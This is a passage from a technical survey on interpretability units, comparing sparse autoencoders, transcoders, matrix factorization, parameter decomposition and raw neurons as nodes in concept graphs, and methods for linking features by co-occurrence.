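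Shafran and colleagues compared SNMF with SAEs on detection and steering. For detection, GPT-4o-mini described each feature from the text that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. More than 75% of the SNMF features responded more to the fitting sentences. SNMF did about as well as large public SAEs, or better, and it beat small SAEs with the same number of features and the same training text. For steering, the researchers amplified each feature while the model continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini graded how strongly the concept came through and how fluent the text was. SNMF beat the SAEs at every layer tested in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. It often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. The researchers left out PCA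 and ICA because earlier work had found both weaker than SAEs in such tests.

The result is not decisive. The main experiments trained SNMF on only 200 sentences, written to illustrate 20 concepts, and used fewer than 500 features. Such a tidy dataset may favour clean features, while the public SAEs had to cover text of every kind. The small SAEs were trained on the same data as SNMF, but Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that training at this scale was unstable. Steering scores were also modest. On Llama, the mean combined score for concept and fluency ranged from 0.10 to 0.45 across layers, though each was graded up to 2. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise describes the method as competitive in small evaluations and large comparisons as scarce.

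In a model from the GPT-2 family, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had some of its own. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying Monday's own neurons raised the logit of "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered those of the other six days. The separation wasn't perfect, since Thursday's neurons also raised "Wednesday" slightly and Saturday's raised "Sunday". A polysemantic neuron that fires for all seven days may be a reusable part of seven concepts, and the other neurons that fire with it can distinguish the days.

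To see whether this was limited to weekdays, Shafran and colleagues factorized the features themselves, which merged specific features into broader ones. They then checked whether a broad feature promoted the tokens that its specific features promoted most. The overlap was 46% on Llama and 37% on Gemma, compared with 5% and zero for randomly paired features.

### Decomposing weights instead of activations

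Parameter decomposition looks for the parts of a network in its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues' method, VPD, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with one reading and one writing direction, much as SVD does, but it allows more pieces than the matrix has dimensions. It trains them so that few are needed on any input and the rest can be removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage. On a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the pieces gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders, were about as easy to interpret, and split concepts less. The team called the approach "more-or-less ready" for larger models in a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. Cao and colleagues cast doubt on this in September 2026. They ran VPD on one weight matrix of Gemma 2 2B and had a judge model pick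 out which of five passages belonged to a different piece from the others. The judge was right 20% of the time, no better than chance. With their own method, which ties each piece of the weights to a feature of the activations, it was right 62% of the time. They have also run their method on Qwen 3 8B, but the main comparison covered a single matrix per model, and no independent group has repeated it.

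### How faults in the features reach the graph

The graph has no node for any part of the activations that the decomposition fails to reconstruct. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the features missed up to 35%. This figure doesn't measure how much of the model's knowledge is missing, because variance doesn't always match importance. Some directions in the residual stream account for a large share of its length but have little direct effect on the next token, and a small unreconstructed part might determine the model's answer.

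Feature splitting gives one concept several nodes. As an SAE's dictionary grows, a feature for numbers may divide into features for dates, prices and percentages. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), many of the new features are narrower versions of old ones. Shafran and colleagues suggest that splitting may partly reflect how models build specific concepts from shared neurons, rather than being purely a fault of SAE training. Splitting also spreads the original node's links over many nodes, so each link may look too weak to include in the graph.

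Absorption is harder to notice, because the general number feature survives but stops firing on dates once a date feature exists. This lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "number" and "date" are perpendicular directions, both present at strength 1 whenever the text mentions a date. Two separate features add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty, while one feature pointing along their combined direction adds only about 1.41 and reconstructs the same vector. The SAE therefore learns a date feature that includes the "number" direction, and the number feature stays inactive on dates. A graph would then show no activity in the "number" node on dates, and a reader could wrongly infer that the model doesn't treat dates as numerical. The same reduction in the penalty favours composite features, such as one for "red triangle" in place of separate features for the colour and the shape.

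Some concepts may not be single directions. Earlier work found that GPT-2 arranges the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 features on an artificial circle and found that the larger SAEs covered it with narrower arcs. Each increase in size lowered the loss slightly, so a large SAE might use features to subdivide a common concept instead of learning a rare one. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun instead make groups of directions switch on and off together, so that one node can be a plane or a larger space. Most of the concepts they found in the vision model DINOv3 had two to four dimensions. Whether language models are similar is an open question.

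The number of nodes therefore depends partly on the dictionary size that the trainer chooses. *Scaling Monosemanticity* used three sizes, of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. About 2%, 35% and 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. That left roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live features for the same layer of the same model. The team used the training loss to choose a size for a given computing budget, but this loss doesn't measure how many concepts the model has. Rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries, so the absence of a node for a small town may only mean that the dictionary was too small. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, so an SAE's features can be checked against the true ones, which aren't known for a real model.

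### Features that fire on most tokens

Some SAE features fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, although SAEs are meant to produce features that are usually inactive. In a graph, these features would be active alongside almost every other feature and could become hubs linked to thousands of unrelated concepts. A graph builder might want to delete them as noise.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether frequently firing features are noise. From the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the directions used by SAE features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. A new SAE trained on what remained learned very few frequently firing features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned the frequent ones again. If SAE training alone produced these features, they should have reappeared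 in both cases, so something in the residual stream must produce them.

The frequent features also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE activation can't be negative, so the SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. A graph could reasonably merge each pair into one node with a signed value. One such pair mostly reproduces the first principal component, so a sparse method can recover part of what PCA finds.

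Sun and colleagues identified what some of these features do. Some track the token's position in a sentence or paragraph, others promote words beginning with a particular letter, and others affect how confident the model is in its next token. Removing one of the directions in this last group changed the spread of the model's predictions far more than removing randomly chosen features did. Such features are real, but they would add little to a graph of facts about the world.

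Features whose meaning seems to depend on the text are the hardest to label. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with this pair pushed the model's writing towards whichever topic the feature had marked in that passage. A judge model comparing the output with examples was unsure in about 4% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 71% when they came from other passages. A node for such a feature can't have a fixed name, although Sun and colleagues concede that the feature might represent a general property that nobody has recognised.

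They explained fewer than half of the frequent features, and they suspect some of the rest are noisy blends of rarer ones. The retraining experiment can't settle this, because it removed all the directions at once. It shows that the space these directions span matters to the SAE, but a different set of directions could span the same space.

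## How learned features compare with neurons as units

Using learned features as the nodes of a graph requires training a dictionary first and accepting its gaps, feature splitting and feature absorption. Neurons need no extra training, and the model computes with them directly. Features are therefore worth the extra work only if people can understand them more easily than neurons, or if they describe the model better.

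### Readability scores

The first comparisons favoured features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* began by checking that its features weren't just copies of neurons, since an SAE on the residual stream might recover what individual neurons in earlier layers had written to it. The researchers took random features from the smallest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet and correlated each one with every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. The researchers inspected some of these pairs and found almost no resemblance in meaning.

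This makes it unlikely that most features are copies of neurons, but features and neurons could still overlap. Suppose a neuron fires equally strongly for 11 unrelated things, all equally rare, and a feature fires for only one of them. The neuron is active whenever the feature is, but their correlation is only about 0.30. With $n$ such things, the correlation is roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The team then compared how easy neurons and features were to interpret. They manually checked 50 random neurons and 50 random features, and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts. For another 100 of each, Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly better for features on average. Features also scored higher when a model rated, from 0 to 3, how well the text that activated each unit matched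 its description.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced tests that need less compute, including detection and fuzzing. A model first reads 40 short passages that activate a unit and writes a description of the unit. In detection, a model uses the description to decide which of a set of new passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model uses the description to decide whether they are the ones that activate the unit. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both tests. A description can pass one test and fail the other. For example, one Gemma feature was described, roughly, as firing on linking verbs. The description scored 0.90 on fuzzing because it picked out the right words, but 0.43 on detection because passages of every kind contain such verbs.

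The median scores for features were well above those for neurons:

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B: SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B: SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B: neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: SAE on the residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| SAE with random, untrained weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
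| Random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

A neuron counted as active only on tokens where it was among the 32 most active in its layer. Raising the cutoff to 256 lowered the neurons' scores slightly. On Llama, the neurons scored no higher than the features of an untrained SAE.

These tests measure whether a reader can predict when a unit fires, but a node in a graph also needs a description of how the unit affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the model produce words about reputation, although the passages that activated it had no simple pattern and its detection score was only 0.6. Across features, those with low fuzzing scores tended slightly to have effects on the output that were easier to describe. A neuron that mainly promotes certain words could also score poorly because the passages that activate it have no simple pattern.

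*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) used the same tests to compare transcoders with SAEs. On Pythia 160M, a small open model, transcoder features scored 85% on fuzzing and 79% on detection, against 75% and 70% for SAE features from a dictionary of the same size. The researchers also tested a skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from the layer's input to its output so that the sparse features don't have to reproduce the linear part. On Gemma 2 2B, the skip transcoder scored 85% on fuzzing, against 81% for the SAE. They didn't test neurons and relied on the earlier result for them, so the ranking of transcoders first, SAEs second and neurons last combines two sets of experiments on mostly different models.

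### Neurons under the same benchmark

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* challenged this ranking by running neurons through SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. It treated each neuron's activation as a feature activation and its output vector as a decoder direction. One version of the method kept only the ten most active neurons at each token. Across five models, neurons and SAEs scored in similar ranges on all eight of the benchmark's measures. Human readers found units that stood for a concept almost as easily among neurons as among SAE features.

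One measure, sparse probing, tests whether a simple classifier can recognise a property of the text, such as its sentiment, from only a few units. In a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the score was 0.846 for the SAE, 0.854 for a transcoder and 0.827 for neurons. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the SAE and the neurons almost tied, at 0.879 and 0.876. Neurons did better on absorption, where lower is better, scoring almost zero on Gemma compared with 0.087 for the SAE and 0.025 for the transcoder.

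The paper's control weakens these results. A version of Gemma 2 2B with random weights scored 0.798 on sparse probing, higher than the 0.768 for the ten most active neurons of the trained model. If a network that has learned nothing can do this well, similar scores for neurons and SAEs are weak evidence of which units are more meaningful. The random network also had almost no absorption, at 0.007. Absorption requires a clean general feature, so neurons may avoid it because they have no such features.

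The ten most active neurons also explained only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70% for the SAE. A graph limited to so few neurons per token would be easy to read but might leave out much of what the layer does.

The paper also compared a transcoder's features with the original neurons and found that most of the features had no similar neuron. It suggests that the transcoder may be producing new features instead of representing the layer's own.

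### Transcoder features that match a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied the features that do have a similar neuron, in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They first had to put neurons in a comparable form, because a gated neuron has two reading vectors and a transcoder feature has one. Shabalin had also worked on the 2025 comparison that favoured transcoders.

When the gate value $g$ is large and positive, the neuron's activation is close to the product $gu$, which can be rewritten as

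$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right].$$

If $u$ is also large and positive, the first square dominates, so the neuron mostly responds to $g+u$, the dot product of the input with $w_{\text{gate}} + w_{\text{up}}$. If $u$ is large and negative, the second square dominates, and the neuron mostly responds to $g-u$, the dot product of the input with $w_{\text{gate}} - w_{\text{up}}$. In the earlier example with $g = 3$ and $u = 2$, the squares are 25 and 1, which gives an approximate activation of 6, compared with the exact value of 5.7.

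Each sign of a gated neuron's activation therefore has a single reading direction, and the researchers counted each sign as a separate unit. They then kept the $k$ most active units at each token and set the rest to zero, with $k$ usually between 32 and 128. With two units per neuron, this turns a Gemma 3 4B layer of 10,240 neurons into a narrow transcoder with 20,480 units.

A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder direction is close to a neuron's reading direction and its decoder direction is close to the same neuron's writing direction. Both pairs of directions must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a match this close is very unlikely to occur by chance. In most of the transcoders, the neuron features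 also formed a cluster clearly separate from the other features.

Neuron features are a minority of the dictionary, but they fire more than ten times as often as other features. The researchers measured their share two-thirds of the way through each model, using the 0.6 threshold. For one family of Gemma 3 transcoders, neuron features rose from 6% of the dictionary in the 1B model to 37% in the 27B model, and their share of all feature activations rose from 58% to 83%. Some increase is unsurprising, because larger models have more neurons while these dictionaries stayed the same size.

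Neuron features produced more than half of the activations in ten of the 13 transcoders by this measure. But the result depends on the threshold and the layers. At a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of each model, their share passes 50% in only seven of the 13, and it is as low as 14% for Qwen 3 1.7B. In the late layers of circuits that researchers trace on single prompts, neuron features make up at least 40% of the features for all but one of the transcoders tested.

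In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fires about a third as often as the neuron it matches, mostly on a subset of the same text. Even features that don't meet the definition of a neuron feature tend to fire when a particular neuron is highly active. When a feature of the public Gemma transcoder fires, the neuron whose weights are closest to the feature's is among the layer's 128 most active neurons 63% of the time, compared with about 1% by chance.

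### Strong and weak activations

If transcoder features pick out only part of a neuron's activity, how readable the neuron is should depend on which part a reader sees. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this with a sorting task. A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then decided which unit a further passage belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when all the passages came from the very top of each unit's activation range, but noticeably worse when the passages came from the whole range.

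This accounts for much of the apparent conflict with the earlier readability scores. In their 2024 tests, Paulo and colleagues scored each description on passages from every tenth of the activation range, and neurons do worst when tested across the full range. They also found that descriptions written only from the passages with the strongest activation were more specific but failed on passages with weaker activation. Shabalin and Piotrowski accept that features score higher on the standard tests, and offer their results as an explanation for the gap.

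The label "French cities" may describe a neuron well at an activation of 20 but poorly at an activation of 3. The label would be accurate if the graph counted the neuron as active only near the top of its range. But the graph would then omit the node at weaker activations, which may still affect the model's answer.

### Word pairs

A unit can help a classifier recognise a concept even if the unit does not stand for that concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran sparse probing on 113 classification tasks and scored each method by AUC, the chance that its classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. With a single unit per task, neurons scored higher than transcoders on all eight models in the main comparison, by an average of between 0.011 and 0.071. On Gemma 3 4B, neurons scored higher on 70 tasks, the transcoder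 scored higher on 18, and the two tied on 25.

The tasks that transcoders consistently won involved bigrams, which are pairs of neighbouring words such as "social security". The researchers therefore built a larger test with 1,500 bigrams. The negative examples contained one of the two words without the other, so a classifier couldn't succeed by detecting just one of the words. In each of Gemma 3 4B's first six layers, classifiers using one neuron averaged an AUC between 0.85 and 0.89, and those using eight reached 0.98 or more. Single transcoder features scored between 0.96 and 0.99.

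These scores suggest a small advantage for transcoders. The researchers then checked whether the passage that most strongly activated each selected unit contained the target bigram. It did for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for none of the neurons. A neuron might fire moderately on "social security" and much more strongly on something unrelated. It could still separate the positive examples from the negative ones, because the unrelated text appears in neither.

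Probing measures whether a unit carries information about a concept, while the second check measures whether the unit responds to that concept most. A readable graph needs the second property, especially if it is a graph of facts, because many names have more than one word. A graph made of neurons might have one node that responds to "New" and another that responds to "York", but no node for the city.

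The 75.6% comes from one dictionary, though. On Qwen 3 4B, a transcoder trained with an extra objective found the bigram for 21.7% of its selected features, and a plain one for only 2.6%, although their AUCs were similar. A transcoder's ability to find specific features therefore depends heavily on its training. Neurons may also do better in mixture-of-experts models, which split each MLP layer into many smaller ones and use only a few of them per token. In one such model, Gemma 4 26B, the neurons found the bigram 20.1% of the time.

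### Matching the layer's output and its response to change

A set of units can be readable without describing the model correctly. To check this, Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced the MLP layers with either the transcoder or the most active neurons and measured two kinds of error. Reconstruction error is the share of the variance in a layer's output that the replacement misses. KL divergence measures how far the altered model's next-token probabilities are from the original model's.

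By themselves, the most active neurons did badly on both measures. On Gemma 3 4B, their reconstruction error was above 1, which is worse than always predicting the average output. The researchers trained one linear map per layer to correct the neurons' combined output. With this correction, neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders, but their reconstruction error was still much higher. The same pattern appeared in other models.

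The two measures disagree because reconstruction error weights every direction in the output equally, while KL divergence reflects only what affects the model's prediction. Suppose a layer writes 10 units along a direction that no later layer reads and 1 unit along a direction that decides between "Paris" and "Lyon". Copying only the first direction captures 99% of the squared length but loses the answer, while copying only the second captures 1% and keeps it. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. However, the comparison favours neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly to lower KL divergence, while transcoders are usually trained only for reconstruction and sparsity.

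Two functions can also give nearly the same outputs and respond differently to a small change in the input. A staircase with very small steps stays close to a ramp everywhere, but it is flat at almost every point. The Jacobian describes this response for an MLP layer. It is a table of how much each number in the output would change if one number in the input changed slightly. For a transcoder with active features $f$, it is the sum of the products of their decoder and encoder directions:

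$$J = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\, e_f^\top.$$

In late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer, each treated as one long list of numbers, had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Neuron features alone also gave about 0.3, while all the other features together gave about 0.05. The same number of raw neurons, with no correction, matched the original layer's Jacobian as well as the transcoder did, or better.

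This matters for any graph that uses transcoder features to predict the effects of a change in the model. The features that don't match a neuron appear to help reproduce the layer's output but to be of little use for predicting how the layer would respond to a change in its input. However, the test somewhat favours features that match neurons. The original layer's Jacobian is a sum over neurons, so features that copy strongly active neurons will naturally resemble it. The Jacobian also describes only very small changes, whereas steering and ablation make large ones.

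A separate experiment shows why a feature with no matching neuron may still have a real function. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained small MLP layers to imitate one of Gemma's. An imitation of the same design and width reproduced 73% of the original neurons closely enough to count as matches. In an imitation a quarter as wide, only about 9% of the original neurons had a match, but combinations of other neurons largely preserved the effect of another 7% on the output. Comparing weights alone would have missed this 7%.

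### Features that change on retraining

Dictionary training starts from random weights, which a computer generates from a number called a seed. If the features are properties of the model, two runs that differ only in the seed should produce the same ones. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this on SAEs and found that runs with different seeds produced mostly different features.

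Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. A feature counted as stable if the other run had a feature whose encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity above 0.7 with its own:

| Dictionary size | Stable features | Neuron features | Both | Share of activations from stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
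| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Quadrupling the dictionary from 256,000 features to a million added only 1,600 stable features, for a total of 22,000. Fewer than half of these match a neuron, even though the total is close to the 20,480 units that result from splitting the layer's neurons by sign. In the smallest dictionary, more than three-quarters of the stable features matched a neuron.

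The stable features also produced only 13.7% of the activations in the largest dictionary. If someone retrained that dictionary with a new seed and built a graph from each version, about 86% of the activity in the first graph would come from nodes with no close counterpart in the second. Nodes for "Paris" and "southern Europe" might replace one for "French cities" and divide its links between them. The number of links a concept has, or which node is a hub, could then depend on the seed.

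The share of unstable features depends on the training method. JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features had 67,000 stable ones but only 13,000 features that matched a neuron, so at least 54,000 stable features didn't match any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain these features, which are the best evidence in the paper that transcoders can reliably find something other than neurons.

Part of the instability comes from the random starting point. In the TopK runs, the encoder directions of neuron features ended up unrelated to their starting directions, while those of the other features had a median similarity of 0.48 with theirs, so many of these other features had apparently settled near their random starting points. When the researchers started the encoders at neuron directions instead, the share of features with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to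 92%. Training reached the same loss faster, which shows that different sets of features can achieve the same low loss.

An unstable feature can still be accurate. The days of the week form a circle in GPT-2, for example, and two training runs may divide such a circle at different points but both describe it correctly. Shabalin and Piotrowski mention this possibility but didn't test it. The practical remedy is to train at least two dictionaries and mark the nodes they share, or to compare groups of similar nodes instead of single ones. This problem doesn't arise with neurons because they are part of the model, so two people who build a neuron graph of the same model start from identical nodes. Retraining the model would change those nodes.

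### Addition and the colour red

Earlier work traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy on sums from about 94% to 23.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched a public transcoder for features that write to the same small part of the layer's output and found 87. Removing the contributions of all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%.

The paper's main text attributes this drop to neuron features, but according to its appendix, only 63 of the 87 features closely matched one of the neurons. Removing those 63 alone lowered accuracy by 19 points, to 75.2%. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, and the researchers regard them as artifacts of incomplete training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy by 64 points, so the 24 seem to matter once the others are gone. They may back up the 63 by carrying some of the same information.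 A graph with only the 63 would identify the right neurons but omit part of how the transcoder represents addition.

Learned features represented the colour red more specifically than neurons did when the researchers asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, no single neuron stood for the colour. One active neuron responded to both "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and a third to similar-looking pieces of words such as "red" and "ted". A transcoder the researchers had trained had features that fired most strongly on "red" alone. A weighted sum of four neurons approximated the decoder direction of one of these features with a similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone.

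A graph of neurons would show three ambiguous nodes, and a reader would have to notice that only one meaning fits all three. The transcoder combines them into a single clear node, much as matrix factorization combined neurons into groups for Monday and Tuesday. But the result again depends on the dictionary. Google's public transcoder for the same layer had no separate feature for "red" in the circuit. It had a neuron feature for each of the three neurons, and one of those features still mixed "red" with "transparent".

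### How far the comparison reaches

The evidence that neurons can compete with features comes mostly from late layers. In the public transcoder for Gemma 3 12B, neuron features produced 12% of the activations in the first half of the model and 43% in the second. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons in early layers may be more polysemantic, which would make learned features more useful there. In Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 1.7B, however, neuron features were more common in the early layers.

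The main experiments used base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, mostly English text, and transcoders that replace one layer at a time. In preliminary results for two cross-layer transcoders, the features that wrote most to later layers tended to be the least like neurons. These features may merge the work of several layers, as their designers intended, or they may describe connections the model doesn't have. How features compare with neurons in mixture-of-experts models is also an open question. A single layer of Qwen 3.5 35B has about 131,600 neurons, half as many as a typical transcoder has features, and a transcoder trained on one such layer matched only about a quarter of the neurons.

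Shabalin and Piotrowski ran no systematic human evaluation, so their readability results rest on one model's judgement of short passages.

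## Links from units that fire together

The linking method that needs the least compute, for both neurons and features, is to run the model over a large body of text and count how often each pair is active together. But raw counts mostly reflect how often each unit is active on its own, so researchers have to correct for that before drawing links.

### From activations to a graph

The procedure has four steps:

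1. Choose a threshold above which a unit counts as active.
2. Choose a window of text, such as a token or a sentence, and count the windows in which both units are active.
3. Divide by some measure of how common the two units are.
4. Keep only the strongest links.

The usual correction in the third step is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of windows containing both units divided by the number containing at least one:

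$$J(A,B) = \frac{n_{AB}}{n_A + n_B - n_{AB}}.$$

Suppose unit A is active in 100 sentences, unit B in 80, and both in 60. At least one is active in 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 sentences, so their Jaccard similarity is 60/120 = 0.5.

Suppose the corpus has 1,000 sentences, and unit C, which fires on commas, is active in 900 of them. If C fires independently of A, the two will share about 90 sentences by chance. That is more than the 60 that A shares with B, so a graph of raw counts would make C the closest neighbour of A and of most other units. Jaccard similarity corrects this, because it gives A and C a score of only 90/910, or about 0.10.

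It doesn't help when both units are common. If an unrelated unit D is also active in 900 sentences, C and D share about 810 by chance, and their Jaccard similarity is 0.82. The phi coefficient avoids this by subtracting what chance would produce. With $N$ windows in total, of which $m_{11}$ contain both units, $m_{00}$ neither, and $m_{10}$ and $m_{01}$ only one of them,

$$\phi = \frac{m_{11}m_{00} - m_{10}m_{01}}{\sqrt{n_A(N-n_A)\,n_B(N-n_B)}}.$$

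This is the ordinary correlation between two on-off variables, and it is zero when the units are independent. Here is how several measures treat the three pairs:

| Measure | A and B (related) | A and C (unrelated) | C and D (unrelated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared sentences | 60 | 90 | 810 |
| Jaccard | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Overlap: shared sentences ÷ total for the rarer unit | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
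| Simple matching: share of sentences where both are on or both off | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Phi | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) compared these four measures and the Dice score, which always ranks pairs in the same order as Jaccard. They used an SAE with 16,000 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and counted two features as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They then divided the features into groups whose members were strongly linked to each other. With two groups, one was active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the prose group split roughly into dialogue and scientific papers. Every measure found the group for code and mathematics, but the groups based on phi best matched the directions of the features' decoder vectors. That match was far closer than shuffled labels would give,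 which rules out coincidence, but it could still be loose.

The meaning of a link depends on the length of the window in which firings are counted. A feature for "Paris" and one for "France" may never fire on the same token, so counting by token would leave them unconnected. A 256-token window would connect them whenever an article mentioned both within that span. Long windows therefore tend to group features by topic. They also make rare units look common. A feature that fires on 1% of tokens, independently at each token, would appear in about 92% of 256-token blocks.

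### Communities and hubs within a layer

Counting by token gives smaller and more specific groups. In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom built such graphs for SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. They computed the Jaccard similarity of every pair of features in a layer, then raised the cutoff for links until no connected group had more than 200 features. This left most features with no links. Many pairs fired together less often than they would if the features were independent, and a small number did so more often.

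Because of the size limit, the cutoff depends on the units that fire together most. In Gemma, many features fired together on the marker that opens each text, which pushed the cutoff very high until the researchers excluded such markers.

Some of the groups had a hub, a feature linked to the others in the group. In one group from the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the hub was linked to seven features, one for each day of the week. The hub was active when the name of any day had no space in front of it, and GPT-2's tokenizer uses different tokens for names with and without that space. Tuesdays activated the hub most, so on its own it looked like another "Tuesday" feature. Comparing it with its neighbours in the graph showed that a label based on its top passages would have been wrong.

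One group of features in Gemma responded to phrases about quantity. Its hub fired on "one of" and related phrases, and other features fired on "some of" and "all of". When the "some of" and "all of" features were active together, the text usually had a phrase with a meaning between the two, such as "most of". "Many of" activated the "some of" feature more strongly, while "almost all of" activated the "all of" feature more strongly. A count based only on whether each feature was active would record the same link for both phrases.

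Clarke and colleagues chose their Gemma examples by searching groups of five to seven features for ones they could interpret, so the examples don't show how common interpretable groups are. Larger SAEs had fewer and smaller groups, possibly because a small SAE has separate features for "red" and "circle", which fire together on red circles, while a large one has a single feature for "red circle". The same association would then be a link in the small SAE's graph and a node in the large SAE's graph.

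A missing link is weak evidence that two concepts are unrelated. In GPT-2, the group for months had no feature for May, although the SAE had a feature for it. In Gemma, a group for number words included "two" through "ten" but not "one". Clarke and colleagues suspect that absorption explains the missing "one".

Units may also belong together because they never fire together. A token can be "Monday" or "Tuesday" but not both, so the day features would have been hard to connect without their hub. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, address this for concepts that lie along a curve, such as days or temperatures, where each feature may cover only a short stretch. They record each feature as on or off and fit an Ising model, a tool from physics that gives each pair a positive coupling if the two tend to be on together and a negative one if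 they tend to exclude each other. Groups with strong couplings of either sign are candidates for parts of one concept, so a graph that keeps only positive links would lose the evidence from negative couplings. On artificial data with known curves, the groups matched the true ones.

### Features in neighbouring layers

Links within a layer can't show how a concept changes as the model processes a token. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, linked features in each layer of GPT-2 Small to features in the next. The full graph has about 300,000 nodes and more than 6 billion possible links. For most measures, they counted a feature as active when it reached 20% of its maximum activation, because the maxima varied so much that any fixed threshold would suit some features and exclude others.

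They used Jaccard similarity, the Pearson correlation between activations, and two measures that treat the earlier and later layers differently. Sufficiency is how often the later feature fires when the earlier one does. Necessity is how often the earlier feature fires when the later one does. If the earlier feature fires on 100 tokens, the later one on 80, and both on 60, sufficiency is 0.6 and necessity is 0.75.

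Many features were passed through, meaning that the next layer had a feature with almost the same activations. A feature for panic could be followed through the first six layers, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 from each layer to the next. This is expected, since a direction that no layer changes stays in the residual stream, where the next SAE can find it. In a graph of concepts, these six nodes should probably be merged into one.

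At a correlation cutoff of 0.95, however, more than half of the features at each layer had no counterpart in the neighbouring layer, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. The researchers looked for the missing features in the part of the activations that the next SAE failed to reconstruct, and found no sign of them. Some may have split or merged. In one chain, an early feature fired on "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a later one fired on it only in court cases.

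Other features looked like logical combinations of earlier ones. A feature for Estonia in the third layer almost never fired unless two second-layer features also fired, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. Balcells and colleagues describe this as resembling an AND gate. They also found OR gates, in which either of two earlier features was almost always sufficient for a later one to fire. In one example, the later feature was for the word "Life", and the earlier ones were for organisations with "Life" in their names and for terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life".

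These measures test only half of each gate's definition. High necessity means that the Estonia feature requires both earlier features, but an AND gate must also fire whenever both are active. Sufficiency doesn't check that an OR gate stays inactive when neither earlier feature is active. The Estonia feature may also be little more than a narrower copy of the feature for Estonian place names.

The links helped check labels. GPT-3.5 had described one feature as responding to padding or cushioning, but its activations had a correlation of 0.99 with those of a feature described as responding to flat objects used for writing or gaming. Both features actually responded to the word "pad".

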